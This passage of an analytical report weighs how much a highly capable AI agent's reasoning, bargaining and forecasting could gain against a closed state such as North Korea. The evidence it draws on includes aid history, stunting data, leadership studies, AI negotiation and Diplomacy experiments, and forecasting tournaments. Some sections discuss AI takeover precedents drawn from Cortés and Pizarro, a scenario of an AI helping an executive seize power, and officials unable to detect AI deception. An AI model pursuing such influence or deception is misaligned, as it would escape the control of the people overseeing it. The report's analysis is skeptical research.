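From 1998, South Korean governments pursued reconciliation with North Korea through aid and investment. Southern firms later employed tens of thousands of northern workers at an industrial zone in Kaesong, which the South closed in 2016 after the North's weapons tests. These efforts did not lead the North to adopt China's approach to markets.

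Outsiders sometimes succeeded with smaller requests. In February 2014 a UN commission of inquiry published a damning report on human rights in North Korea. The UN human rights office's *Situation of human rights in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2025) describes how the government rejected the commission's report but at first became more willing to talk. The government proposed high-level meetings, invited the High Commissioner and discussed technical help. It reversed several of these steps after the Security Council put North Korea's human rights on its agenda that December.

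A few areas still improved. The government ratified the UN disability convention in 2016 and let the UN's expert on disability rights visit the next year. People with disabilities, whom the authorities used to expel from cities, can now live in Pyongyang. Former prisoners reported slightly less violence from guards. OHCHR can't establish that outside pressure caused these changes, but none of them threatened the leadership.

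Vaccination is a clearer example. According to OHCHR, immunisation rates exceeded 96% before the pandemic and fell below 42% by mid-2021, while the border was closed. In 2022 there were no vaccines in stock, so no children or pregnant women received routine doses. In 2023 and 2024 the government ran a national catch-up campaign with help from UNICEF, the UN children's agency. The health service had lacked vaccines and an open border, and better reasoning would not have replaced either.

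The change in children's height is more surprising. Cho Jin-woo (2026) reported in Korean for Voice of America that the share of young children who were stunted fell from 52.5% in 2000 to 16.6% in 2024. The share of children who died before the age of five fell from 10% to 1.7%. The dictatorship never liberalised, so if these figures are roughly right, children's growth can evidently improve this much without political reform.

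It would also make a campaign very hard to evaluate. Stunting fell by about 15 points per decade on average. The invented campaign in the test case lowers it by five points in ten years, so an evaluator who misjudged the trend by a third could miss the whole effect or find one that wasn't there. The causes of the decline are also hard to separate, because recovery from the famine, private trade, foreign food aid and vaccination all contributed at about the same time.

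These figures are uncertain. The Global Hunger Index (2026) lacked the data to give North Korea a score. It provisionally rated hunger there as "serious" and said that complete data might have raised the rating to "alarming". OHCHR gives malnutrition rates of over 40% among children under five for the past decade, which is hard to reconcile with stunting of 16.6%. The OHCHR figure may reflect the estimate, repeated in UNRIC's *North Korea*, that more than 40% of the whole population is undernourished. Researchers base such estimates largely on national food supplies, not on measurements of people. The UN has had no international staff in the country since 2020, so outsiders can't easily check any of these numbers.

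*Studying Economic Black Holes* (Haggard, Kim and Lee, 2024) reviews six ways of studying economies that release little reliable data: satellite images, aid agencies' reports, trade data, market prices, surveys of refugees and official documents. All are imperfect, and even together they may not answer basic questions. For example, it can be hard to tell whether North Korea's economy is growing or shrinking (Kiderra, *In the World's Economic Black Holes, Data Still Leaks Out*). A capable agent could combine these sources faster and perhaps better than anyone has so far, but it could not recover information they don't contain, such as a clinic's records from a satellite photograph.

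### Foreign media and the penalties since 2020

Outsiders have tried to reach the North Korean public mainly through radio broadcasts and smuggled films and dramas. For years the risks to the audience were limited. People the police caught could often pay a bribe, and escapees told OHCHR that the authorities used to give those arrested for watching foreign media a course of "revolutionary" education and then release them.

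The North Korean government has closed much of this gap. A 2020 law allows the death penalty for distributing material from "hostile" nations. Inspectors from a special unit, Group 109, search homes, computers and radios without warrants. OHCHR describes public executions for distributing foreign media. According to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: North Korea* (2026), police in Haeju reportedly arrested two people in March 2025 for watching South Korean television. They face up to five years of forced labour.

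OHCHR based its account on other reports and on interviews with 314 victims and witnesses who had left the country. Far fewer people have escaped since the border closed, so evidence about the most recent years comes from a small and unusual group. Even so, the laws leave little doubt about the direction of policy.

North Korean officials respond so severely to foreign media that they seem to believe it has changed how people see their government. They could be wrong, and no one has found a North Korean equivalent of Dresden that would let researchers compare viewers with non-viewers. Some people apparently still watch despite the danger, but as in East Germany, they may want entertainment more than politics.

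The campaign has also lost government support. In 2025 the United States cut funding for independent broadcasts into North Korea, and South Korea scaled back its own programmes, according to Human Rights Watch's *North Korea* (2026). The cuts had nothing to do with the quality of the broadcasts. An agent doing similar work would have needed to persuade two democratic governments to keep paying, which may be easier than persuading the North Korean government.

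New technology has not let outsiders communicate directly with most North Koreans either. OHCHR cites an estimate that 50% to 80% of North Koreans owned a mobile phone by 2022, but the phones run only approved applications, and hardly anyone can use the internet. An agent that excels at conversation could therefore talk to almost no one there. It might disguise smuggled files better than people do, but a single mistake could get the recipient killed.

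### Food and control in 2025 and 2026

Until 2020 the government tolerated informal markets and even helped them expand. OHCHR reports that the government has since labelled private trade "anti-socialist", shortened market hours and largely taken over the sale of grain and medicine. The state now depends less on the traders who defeated the currency reform. It also controls what many families can earn, because trade had been their main income.

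Food prices give some idea of the effect. ASIAPRESS's *North Korea's Economy Seen Through a Large-Scale Price Survey (4)* (2026), which draws on contacts in four places in the north of the country, reports that the price of a kilogram of rice rose from 5,600 won in January 2023 to 38,500 won in June 2026. Corn, the cheaper staple, rose from 3,400 to 8,500 won over the same period, then reached 15,600 won in August. A monthly wage at a state enterprise is about 35,000 to 50,000 won, enough for one or two kilograms of rice.

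That comparison is slightly misleading because the state raised official wages more than tenfold at the end of 2023, so on paper a wage buys more rice now than it did at the start of that year. But few families live on official wages, and OHCHR says most workers receive little or none of what they are due. A household budget is more informative. Fakti.bg's *Prices in North Korea* (2026), using ASIAPRESS's research, describes a family of three in the city of Hyesan who earn 210,000 won a month, mostly from making wigs. They need about 50 kilograms of grain. Their whole income would have bought 25 kilograms of corn in May, and 13 kilograms at August's price.

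These are northern towns far from the main farming areas, so conditions elsewhere may be better. Policy is also not the only cause. In April, state media announced an unusual and severe drought, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea faces severe drought* (2026). ASIAPRESS hasn't yet explained the August rise in corn prices. Large quantities of Russian wheat have also reached the state grain shops since about February. Low stunting rates and high prices can both be real, because height reflects several years of food and illness, while prices can double in three months.

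A better adviser might improve farming methods, drought plans and vaccine supply, since a leader who wants to look competent has reason to accept help with them. In 2024 the government began a plan to build 20 rural factories a year for ten years, and an adviser might persuade it to have some of them produce fortified food for infants. Persuading it to restore private grain trade would be much harder, because the leadership has spent years taking back control of that trade and knows what the traders did in 2010.

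### Waiting for an opening

In China, Chile and Myanmar, outsiders gained influence after a change they had not caused. The obvious strategy is to prepare and wait.

| Country | Opening | Outside preparation | How long the opening lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Mao's death and the new leadership, 1976–78 | Very little | Decades, with a setback in 1989 |
| Chile | Coup, 1973 | 16 years of training and campaigning | The programme outlasted the dictatorship, which ended in 1990 |
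| Myanmar | Army's planned handover, 2011 | Two decades of sanctions and diplomacy | Ten years |
| North Korea | Response to the UN inquiry, 2014 | Years of UN reporting | Ten months |

If a useful opening again has a 5% chance of appearing each year, there is a 30% chance of one by the stunting campaign's policy deadline in year seven. Over 16 years, the length of the wait in Chile, the chance would be 56%. An agent willing to help any of several countries could prepare in ten unrelated ones at once, which would give it a 97% chance of at least one opening in seven years, but this wouldn't help children in the countries where no opening appeared.

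The famous cases make waiting for an opening look more reliable than it is, since historians seldom write about plans whose opening never came. Chile's economists could also wait at little risk, because they lived in a democracy and had university posts and a newspaper page. In a police state, people who share an unapproved plan may lose their jobs or freedom. If a network loses 10% of its members a year and can't replace them, only about a fifth remain after 16 years. An agent could write the 189-page plan in an afternoon, so having one ready would be no great advantage. But Chile's economists needed years to put a hundred people where a new government would find and trust them.

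It can also be hard to tell whether a regime is opening up. In 2012, soon after coming to power, Kim Jong Un promised that North Koreans would never have to tighten their belts again, and escapees told OHCHR that people had felt hopeful. Purges began the following year. An outsider who had called on every contact in 2012 would have exposed them all, but waiting for proof would have meant missing whatever chance there was. A cautious agent could begin with requests that do no harm if the regime turns out not to be opening up, such as vaccines or equipment for measuring children.

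## What differences in ability have been worth

To study what differences in ability are worth, researchers can compare human leaders who score differently on tests of ability, or make stronger AI models bargain with weaker ones. They can't test directly how China's reforms or North Korea's famine would have gone with cleverer advisers.

### Swedish mayors, managers and doctors

For decades the Swedish army tested the reasoning of about 90% of the country's young men. In *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues matched the scores of men born between 1951 and 1980 to their later careers. Scores run from 1 to 9, with an average of 5.1 and a standard deviation of 1.9. Psychologists also interviewed recruits who scored at least 5 and rated their leadership potential from 1 to 9.

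| Occupation in 2011 | Cognitive score | Standard deviations above the average man | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 6.1 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 5.9 |

Barak and Edelman cite these cognitive scores to support their diminishing-returns argument. Jobs that they think require longer-term decisions, or decisions about more people, tend to pay more, although the people in them score lower. The heads of large companies, for example, earned about three times as much as doctors. Barak and Edelman infer that societies and firms don't choose their leaders mainly for intellect, and that a very intelligent AI system might be more useful as an engineer than as a chief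 executive.

However, the scores show who gets each job, not how much better a cleverer person would do it. If Sweden chose its mayors by lottery, the average mayor would score about 5.1, however much a mayor's ability mattered to the town. Medical schools select applicants largely on grades, while voters never see a candidate's test results. Many clever people may also prefer medicine to politics. To measure what ability is worth within a job, researchers would have to compare, for instance, how much schools improved under cleverer and less clever mayors of similar towns.

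Some of the Swedish figures suggest that ability matters more in bigger jobs. Average scores rise from failed council candidates (5.5) to councillors (5.9), mayors and members of parliament, and from the heads of small firms to those of large ones. Elected politicians also score higher than their brothers, and that gap is about 70% as large as the gap between politicians and the population, so family background can't explain most of the difference. Parties and company boards may promote clever people because they do the work better, or clever people may just be better at getting promoted.

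### Intelligence and leadership

Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004), in *Intelligence and leadership*, combined 151 samples and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership, on a scale where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation rose to 0.27 when they adjusted for leaders in the samples varying less in intelligence than the general population.

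Intelligence has a correlation of 0.27 with leadership, so it accounts for about 7% of the variation in leadership (the square of the correlation, $0.27^2 \approx 0.07$). Personality, experience, circumstances and everything else account for the rest.

Intelligence can be a useful guide to leadership even if it explains only seven per cent of the variation. If both qualities follow a bell curve, about 59% of people in the top half for intelligence are also in the top half for leadership, compared with 41% of those in the bottom half for intelligence. A company that hires thousands of managers would benefit from choosing the cleverer ones, but a ruler who appoints a single adviser might not notice the difference.

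Judge and his colleagues also found a stronger link between intelligence and leadership when other people rated the leader's intelligence than when a written test measured it. This may be because people assume that someone who leads well must be intelligent.

### When cleverness stops impressing people

More intelligence might help a leader only up to a point. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed in 1985 that followers can't fully understand a leader who is more than one standard deviation cleverer than they are, while anyone cleverer than the leader is a potential critic. Let $z$ be the number of standard deviations by which the leader exceeds the group's average, and $\Phi(z)$ the share of a bell curve below $z$. The leader's influence is then the share of the group who are less clever but can still follow, minus the share who are cleverer:

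$$I(z) = [\Phi(z) - \Phi(z-1)] - [1 - \Phi(z)].$$

This is greatest at $z = \tfrac{1}{2} + \ln 2$, or about 1.2. Beyond that point, being cleverer loses a leader more followers, because they can't keep up, than it removes critics who could have objected.

*Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) tested this on 379 middle managers, 171 of whom had complete data, including an intelligence test. On average, about eight colleagues, mostly subordinates, rated each manager. The theory predicted that ratings for good leadership would peak at an IQ of about 124, because the average subordinate probably had an IQ of about 106. The ratings peaked at about 120 and had begun to fall by 128.

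The fall in ratings among the highest-scoring managers is based on very few people. The managers' average IQ was about 111, and if their scores followed a bell curve, only about 14 of the 171 scored above 128. The ratings also measure how colleagues saw the managers, not what they achieved, and the two can differ. Antonakis and his colleagues cite research in which more brilliant American presidents seem to have performed better in office, but the most brilliant won their elections by the narrowest margins.

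The theory also assumes that clever leaders don't simplify what they say. Antonakis and colleagues accept that if they did, and their listeners accepted the simpler message, being hard to follow would no longer be a problem. More intelligence would then always help, though by less and less. A capable agent communicates better than the best humans, so it should be able to explain a food programme to any district official. It might still lose influence if a minister, knowing that it is far cleverer than he is, worries that he couldn't tell if it were deceiving him.

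### Educated rulers

Few heads of government have published test scores, so economists have used education instead. In *Do Educated Leaders Matter?* (2011), Timothy Besley, José Montalvo and Marta Reynal-Querol built on the earlier study of leaders who died in office and found that economies tended to grow faster under more educated leaders. But in *What Good Is a College Degree?* (2016), Nicholas Carnes and Noam Lupu found that degree holders generally did no better than others among national leaders, members of the US Congress and Brazilian mayors.

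Even if a leader dies at a random time, the successor's education isn't random, since a country about to reform may prefer an economist to a general. Education is also an imperfect measure of ability. Among Swedish men its correlation with the cognitive score is 0.51, so each explains only about a quarter of the variation in the other. Whichever side is right about degrees, the result is weak evidence of what greater reasoning ability would be worth.

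### Why human results can't be extended

All these studies compare people who differ only modestly in ability. This lowers the correlations they find, a problem that statisticians call range restriction. Suppose each unit of ability improves a leader's results by $b$, ability has a standard deviation of $s$, and everything else that affects results has a combined standard deviation of $e$. If ability is unrelated to the other influences, the correlation between ability and results is

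$$r = \frac{bs}{\sqrt{b^2s^2 + e^2}}.$$

With $b = 1$, $s = 1$ and $e = 3.57$, the correlation is 0.27, the figure Judge and his colleagues found. The correlation would fall to 0.14 if ability varied half as much and rise to 0.94 if it varied ten times as much, even though a unit of ability has the same effect in all three cases. A weak correlation among humans is therefore compatible with a very large effect from a much larger gap in ability.

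But this assumes that every extra unit of ability keeps adding the same amount, and no study of humans can check that beyond the cleverest humans. On a straight line with a slope of 0.27, an agent ten standard deviations cleverer than the average person would be 2.7 standard deviations better as a leader, or roughly the best of 290 people. On the curve for the middle managers, the same agent would be a hopeless leader. Neither forecast is reliable. The agent's IQ would be 250, which is undefined because an IQ score expresses a person's rank among other people and no human ranking extends that far.

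### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Some writers on AI risk look for larger advantages in the history of conquest. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, argued in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly, even with only somewhat better technology and strategy than its opponents. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly write in *How smart could a superintelligence get?* that human groups, such as the conquistadors, have repeatedly used fairly small advantages in science, technology and planning to dominate others. Because all these people had much the same brains, Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI system with better reasoning to have a far larger advantage.

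The conquerors had several advantages at once:

| Conqueror | Weapons | Disease | Local allies | Knowledge and experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, Mexico, 1519–21 | Steel, horses, guns | Smallpox struck the Aztec capital in 1520 | Tens of thousands, above all from Tlaxcala | Decades of Spanish conquest in the Caribbean |
| Francisco Pizarro, Peru, 1532–33 | Steel, horses, a few guns | An epidemic, probably smallpox, had killed the previous emperor | Peoples whom the Incas had subdued | Cortés's example |
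| Afonso de Albuquerque, Indian Ocean, 1507–15 | Ships with heavy cannon | No advantage | Some, as at Goa | About ten years of Portuguese voyages there |

Afonso's career shows that disease wasn't always necessary. But he depended on naval guns, and he took ports such as Goa and Malacca rather than whole empires.

Pizarro is the best example of what knowledge was worth. With fewer than 200 men, he seized the Inca ruler Atahualpa from among Atahualpa's own followers, much as Cortés had seized Moctezuma. Atahualpa had probably never heard of Mexico, so he had no reason to expect the trick. The epidemic had also left the succession open, and he was just finishing a civil war over it. Pizarro still needed swords and horses to carry out the plan.

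Cortés's alliances come closest to influence. Through his interpreter, Malintzin, he learned which peoples resented Aztec rule and offered to fight beside them. The Tlaxcalans had been at war with the Aztecs for generations, but they joined him only after fighting him. An agent might find resentful officials in a closed state faster than Cortés found the Tlaxcalans, but without an army it would need something else to offer them.

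The conquerors had better weapons and knew things their opponents didn't, but nobody has shown that they reasoned better. A well-funded human organisation can also buy equipment and study past cases, so these conquests are weak evidence that greater ability gives an advantage. In a closed state, the government may even have the advantage in knowledge, because its police know far more than any outsider about who is talking to whom.

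Famous conquests are also a biased sample, because failed expeditions are less likely to become famous. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men and the same kinds of weapons as Cortés, and only four survived. An agent therefore can't estimate its odds from three successes. This is consistent with Kokotajlo's claim, which is only that such conquests are occasionally possible.

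### Bargaining between stronger and weaker AI models

AI models can differ in ability much more than human managers do, and researchers can hold everything else constant. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes four parallel markets in which the company's models traded second-hand goods for 69 of its employees in December 2025. In two of the markets, Anthropic randomly assigned each employee's agent to run on either Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest.

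For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20, so the advantage was roughly 13% when selling and 12% when buying. Employees with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect.

The employees with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, employees rated Haiku's deals at 4.06 and Opus's at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, which could easily be chance. These were friendly colleagues trading cheap goods, and the only items they actually exchanged came from a market where everyone had Opus. A ministry that regularly bought flour would probably check prices more carefully.

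If the agent could buy fortified flour 12% more cheaply, the same budget would feed about 14% more children. That would be a real gain for the stunting campaign, but a good human buyer might achieve much of the same saving.

Stronger models usually bargain better in other experiments too. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), larger versions of the Qwen model got better deals than smaller ones as both buyers and sellers, though the choice of seller mattered more. In *The Language of Bargaining* (2026), the stronger of two older models did not do better in every role. As a seller in English, GPT-4o gained 19 to 20 points while the weaker GPT-3.5 gained less than one, but GPT-3.5 did very well as a buyer.

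Good bargaining can also benefit both sides. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulated supply contracts and measured what share of the greatest possible joint gain the two sides achieved. The strongest group of models achieved 98.9%, the middle group 96.4% and the weakest 91.0%. Ability explained about two-thirds of the variation that the experiment produced in this share. But even a perfect negotiator could have added only 1.1 percentage points to the strongest group's result. If a ministry and a flour mill already have a nearly ideal contract, a far more capable agent can add little to their joint gain and would do better to look for a deal that nobody has thought of.

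Kastner's scenario of an AI system that helps a chief executive into power relies on the system knowing what every important person wants. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) suggests this may not be enough. In negotiations over several issues at once, models could usually identify what the other side valued but didn't consistently use this to get better terms. Giving them a template for proposing exchanges made their offers clearer but no more effective. Over several rounds, they had trouble making each concession conditional on getting one in return. This weakness may be temporary, since developers could train models on whole negotiations instead of single replies.

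### Strategy games with many players

Diplomacy, a board game about Europe before the First World War, is closer to politics than selling is. Seven players negotiate in private, form alliances and often betray them. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (*Democratizing Diplomacy*, 2025) had different AI models play France against six copies of the same small model. Larger models generally scored higher. The correlation between a model's score and its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers, was 0.65, so general ability, as measured by that rating, explained about 42% of the variation in scores.

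Two of the best players were OpenAI's o3 and Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. When players couldn't send messages, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points, roughly the value of three extra supply centres, the territories that players compete for. With messages allowed, its lead was only 0.65 points, which chance could easily explain. o3 stayed on unusually good terms with the other players even as its army grew, and Duffy and his colleagues suspect that this made it less likely to take territory from its allies. Those good relations didn't obviously help o3 win, though with only 20 games for each model, the difference between 3.1 and 0.65 could itself be luck.

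A stronger player can also lose often when there are many opponents. *DipLLM* (2025) trained a language model to play Diplomacy without messages and tested it against six copies of rival programs. It won 22.3% of its games, a substantial advantage given that seven equal players would each win at most one game in seven, or about 14%. An agent trying to influence a government would also face many independent players, although it might need only some of them to cooperate.

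Better preparation sometimes helped as much as a better model might have. Duffy and colleagues rewrote the instructions for a small model, Devstral-Small, telling it to attack more and stop wasting turns on defence. It won nine games out of ten with the new instructions, up from three out of ten with the original ones. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that in any fair comparison between a capable agent and a human organisation, the organisation should be well prepared too.

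## What better information and forecasts have been worth

Even a well-prepared organisation can back the wrong policy. Suppose the stunting campaign has to choose between two feeding programmes. One would succeed 30% of the time and the other 20%, but nobody knows which is which. Choosing at random gives a 25% chance of success. An adviser who can tell which programme is better raises that by five percentage points, to 30%.

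Let the success rates be $a$ and $b$, with $a$ the higher, and let $q$ be the probability that the adviser picks the better programme. The gain over a coin toss is then

$$qa + (1-q)b - \frac{a+b}{2} = \left(q-\frac{1}{2}\right)(a-b).$$

A competent human adviser might already be right 70% of the time, which leaves less for a capable agent to add.

| Success rates | Gain from perfect knowledge over a coin toss | Gain over an adviser who is right 70% of the time |
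|---|---|---|
| 30% and 28% | 1 point | 0.6 points |
| 30% and 20% | 5 points | 3 points |
| 60% and 10% | 25 points | 15 points |

Large differences offer the most, but they are also the easiest for a human to notice.

An agent might also foresee which programme will work in a given country and period. If the two programmes, with 30% and 20% chances of success, succeed or fail independently, at least one works 44% of the time ($1 - 0.7 \times 0.8$). Perfect foresight would therefore raise the chance of success from 30% to 44%. In the other 56% of cases neither works, so no forecast can help. An agent that invented a third programme with a 50% chance of success would do better than 44% without any foresight. Inventing new options is a separate skill from forecasting, and may be more useful.

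All this knowledge is worthless if the minister has already promised the contract to his brother-in-law.

### Experts over five years and twenty-five

From 1987 to 2003, Philip Tetlock collected some 28,000 predictions from specialists about political and economic events, mostly one to five years ahead. Participants divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between, according to *Expert Political Judgment*, a summary of his 2005 book of the same name. The average expert was slightly more accurate than random guessing and slightly less accurate than a simple rule that predicted more of the same, according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*.

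Forecasters who tried to explain everything by one big idea, whom Tetlock called "hedgehogs", did worse than "foxes", who combined many smaller ideas. Kokotajlo (2019) points out in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that even foxes did worse than simple statistical rules.

Tetlock thinks that reviewers have exaggerated how badly the experts did. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) revisits forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists in nuclear weapons predicted better than other people which countries would acquire them, but specialists in borders had no such advantage in predicting where borders would move. Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly, and they warn that the samples were small and that forecasters had little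 time to think.

They also note that experts in the original study had trouble predicting changes of leader or policy more accurately than past averages did. Those are the events that people running a campaign in a closed state would most want to foresee. Stunting may be easier to predict because it changes slowly. Population also changes slowly, and Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes a 1980 forecast of 6.35 billion people in 2000, which was only 3% or 4% too high. One accurate forecast is weak evidence, though, and most old long-range forecasts are too vague to score.

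### What the best forecasters achieved

Between 2011 and 2015, an American intelligence research agency, IARPA, ran a forecasting tournament with hundreds of questions, such as whether a clash in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. Most looked between one month and one year ahead. The tournament used the Brier score, which measures squared error. For a yes-or-no question it is

$$B = 2(f-o)^2,$$

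where $f$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and even odds always score 0.5. Someone who is 80% confident and right 80% of the time averages 0.32, which Kokotajlo puts in the middle of the field. The best participants scored about as well as someone who is 93% confident and right 93% of the time (0.13).

The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers. Each year it named the top 2% "superforecasters" and put them in teams. About 70% of them stayed in the top group the following year, so luck doesn't explain most of their success. Intelligence, political knowledge, teamwork and frequently revising forecasts all helped. The project also gave randomly chosen volunteers a one-hour training module, which improved accuracy in all four years. A human organisation could copy most of these methods.

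Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary volunteers looking 100 days ahead. On another measure, which Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* takes from a 2015 study, superforecasters at 300 days matched ordinary forecasters at 60 days. Exceptional skill therefore extended forecasts by roughly 200 to 240 days. If errors in politics grow exponentially, as Heninger and Johnson describe for chaotic systems, a similar improvement in skill would add about the same number of days again. If skill instead multiplies how far ahead people can forecast, the same improvement would add years. Too few of the tournament's questions lasted longer than a year to show which is right.

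### The comparison with secret information

Superforecasters are famous for supposedly forecasting about 30% better than intelligence analysts who had access to classified information. The analysts' forecasts came from a prediction market on the US government's classified network, where people traded contracts that paid out if an event happened. A price of 60 cents for a contract that paid a dollar was treated as a forecast of a 60% chance.

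*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities and Yagudin, 2022), by members of the research consultancy Arb, identifies several problems with the claim. The winning forecasts combined those of thousands of ordinary volunteers with those of a few dozen superforecasters, and nobody had compared superforecasters alone with the analysts. The original researchers had also picked the best method of combining forecasts after seeing the results, although they replied that several other methods did almost as well. When the volunteers traded on their own market, they were only about as accurate as the analysts. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse.

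Much of the advantage therefore came from how the project combined forecasts. It gave more weight to people with good records, then pushed the result towards 0% or 100%. That push can make sense when forecasters have different evidence. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each finds a different piece of independent evidence that raises their estimate to 70%. Someone with both pieces should estimate 84%, but the average of the two estimates is still 70%.

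The two markets' similar accuracy suggests that secret information added little on these questions. But a commenter on the Arb review noted that analysts may have been trading outside their specialities, and a market can't show what a specialist on one country knows. Secret information may also be more useful in a country where newspapers print only what the government wants.

Comparing the classified market with ordinary intelligence reports is also difficult, because the reports use words such as "likely" rather than probabilities. For *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, readers converted the wording of 41 reports into probabilities. The market was more accurate in this comparison, but technicalities and Yagudin cite a criticism that the reports' apparent accuracy depended heavily on who read them.

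Few officials used the market's forecasts anyway. It attracted about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, but one official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited it, and its funding ended in 2020. For *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (2022), Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz interviewed 25 national security professionals about the reasons. Sixty per cent mentioned bureaucratic politics, including analysts having no professional reason to use the forecasts, and 56% said that analysts or decision-makers weren't interested in probabilities. Almost half thought people didn't know how accurate the market was. Only 8% blamed the difficulty of using it. The interviewees all knew about these forecasting projects, so they may not be typical, but their answers fit what happened in American cities that dropped policies they had tested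 successfully.

### What 13,000 facts about a child can predict

An agent with access to every clinic and school record in a country might try to predict individual lives. *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar test, known as the Fragile Families Challenge. The data covered more than 4,000 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables spanning the years from a child's birth to age nine. 160 teams used it to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams saw the outcomes for half the families and had to predict the rest.

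The best entries explained about 20% of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. Explaining 20% of the variation reduces the typical error by only 11%, since $\sqrt{1-0.2} \approx 0.89$. A simple model with four variables, including the mother's education and the child's earlier grades, did almost as well as the best entry.

The sample of 4,000 families may have been too small for complicated methods, or the surveys may have asked the wrong questions. When some of the same researchers later interviewed 40 of the families, they found that important facts were missing from the data and that some decisive events happened only after the child was nine. A capable agent could ask better questions, but it couldn't collect data on events that hadn't happened yet.

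The campaign can work with averages, since clinics can reach every infant in a poor district without knowing which ones would otherwise be stunted.

### When people copy one another

A message's success can be hard to predict, even for someone who knows how good the message is. Salganik, Dodds and Watts showed this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They built a website where about 14,000 visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the titles and the bands' names. The researchers randomly divided the rest among eight separate "worlds", each of which showed how often earlier visitors in that world had downloaded each song.

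All eight worlds began with the same songs and no downloads, but different songs became hits. The songs judged best by visitors who saw no download counts rarely did very badly, and those judged worst rarely did very well. The songs in between could finish almost anywhere. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th among the visitors who saw no counts, but it came first in one world and 40th in another.

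Popular songs were also more dominant when visitors could see download counts, because a few early downloads attracted more listeners, who added more downloads. To predict which songs would become most popular, someone who knew every visitor's taste would still have needed to know who arrived first and which songs they happened to try.

A campaign might try to create the early lead. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts swapped songs' download counts so that unpopular songs looked popular. For many songs the false popularity became real, but the best songs gradually recovered, so the deception was better at promoting mediocre songs than at holding back very good ones. Visitors also downloaded fewer songs overall. Downloading a free song is much easier than changing how one feeds a baby, so a false impression of popularity might have less effect on mothers who can see what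 happens to their neighbours' children.

### Forecasting social change and what works

Social scientists don't seem to be much better than other people at predicting how society will change. In 2020, the Forecasting Collaborative asked 86 teams, mostly of social scientists, to predict monthly changes over the next year in measures such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias in the United States. *Insights into the Accuracy of Social Scientists' Forecasts of Societal Change* (2023) reports that their forecasts were on average no more accurate than simple statistical models or the combined guesses of ordinary Americans. The forecasts began early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when prediction was unusually difficult. Teams did better if they knew the subject, used past data and kept their models simple.

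It would matter more to the campaign whether experts can predict which programme works, and the evidence on this is mixed. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), DellaVigna and Pope asked 208 academics to predict how well different payments and messages would motivate people to do a dull typing task. The average of their forecasts was quite accurate, and better than 96% of the individual forecasts.

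Experts were much less successful at predicting the results of *Megastudies Improve the Impact of Applied Behavioural Science* (2021), in which Milkman and colleagues tested 54 ways of getting some 61,000 American gym members to exercise more. Almost half the programmes increased visits while they were running, but outside judges couldn't predict which would work best. It may be easier to predict how much effort people will make at a keyboard for a few minutes than whether they will go to the gym for a month.

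AI systems can do the easier kind of prediction too. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4, a language model from 2023, to predict the results of 70 American survey experiments. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects, though it was less accurate for field experiments. An agent could use such predictions to discard weak messages with little effort, but it would still have to test feeding programmes in real districts. Milkman and her colleagues found their best programme by trying all 54, which any organisation with enough money and permission could do.

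### AI forecasters in 2026

Since 2024, ForecastBench has compared AI systems with superforecasters, using only questions whose answers nobody knows yet. At first the AI systems did worse (*ForecastBench*, 2024). In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

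Some of the questions are about future values of published statistics, such as share prices or counts of violent incidents. AI systems had already matched superforecasters on these questions in May. Other questions come from prediction markets and often concern one-off events. In July, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on these as well.

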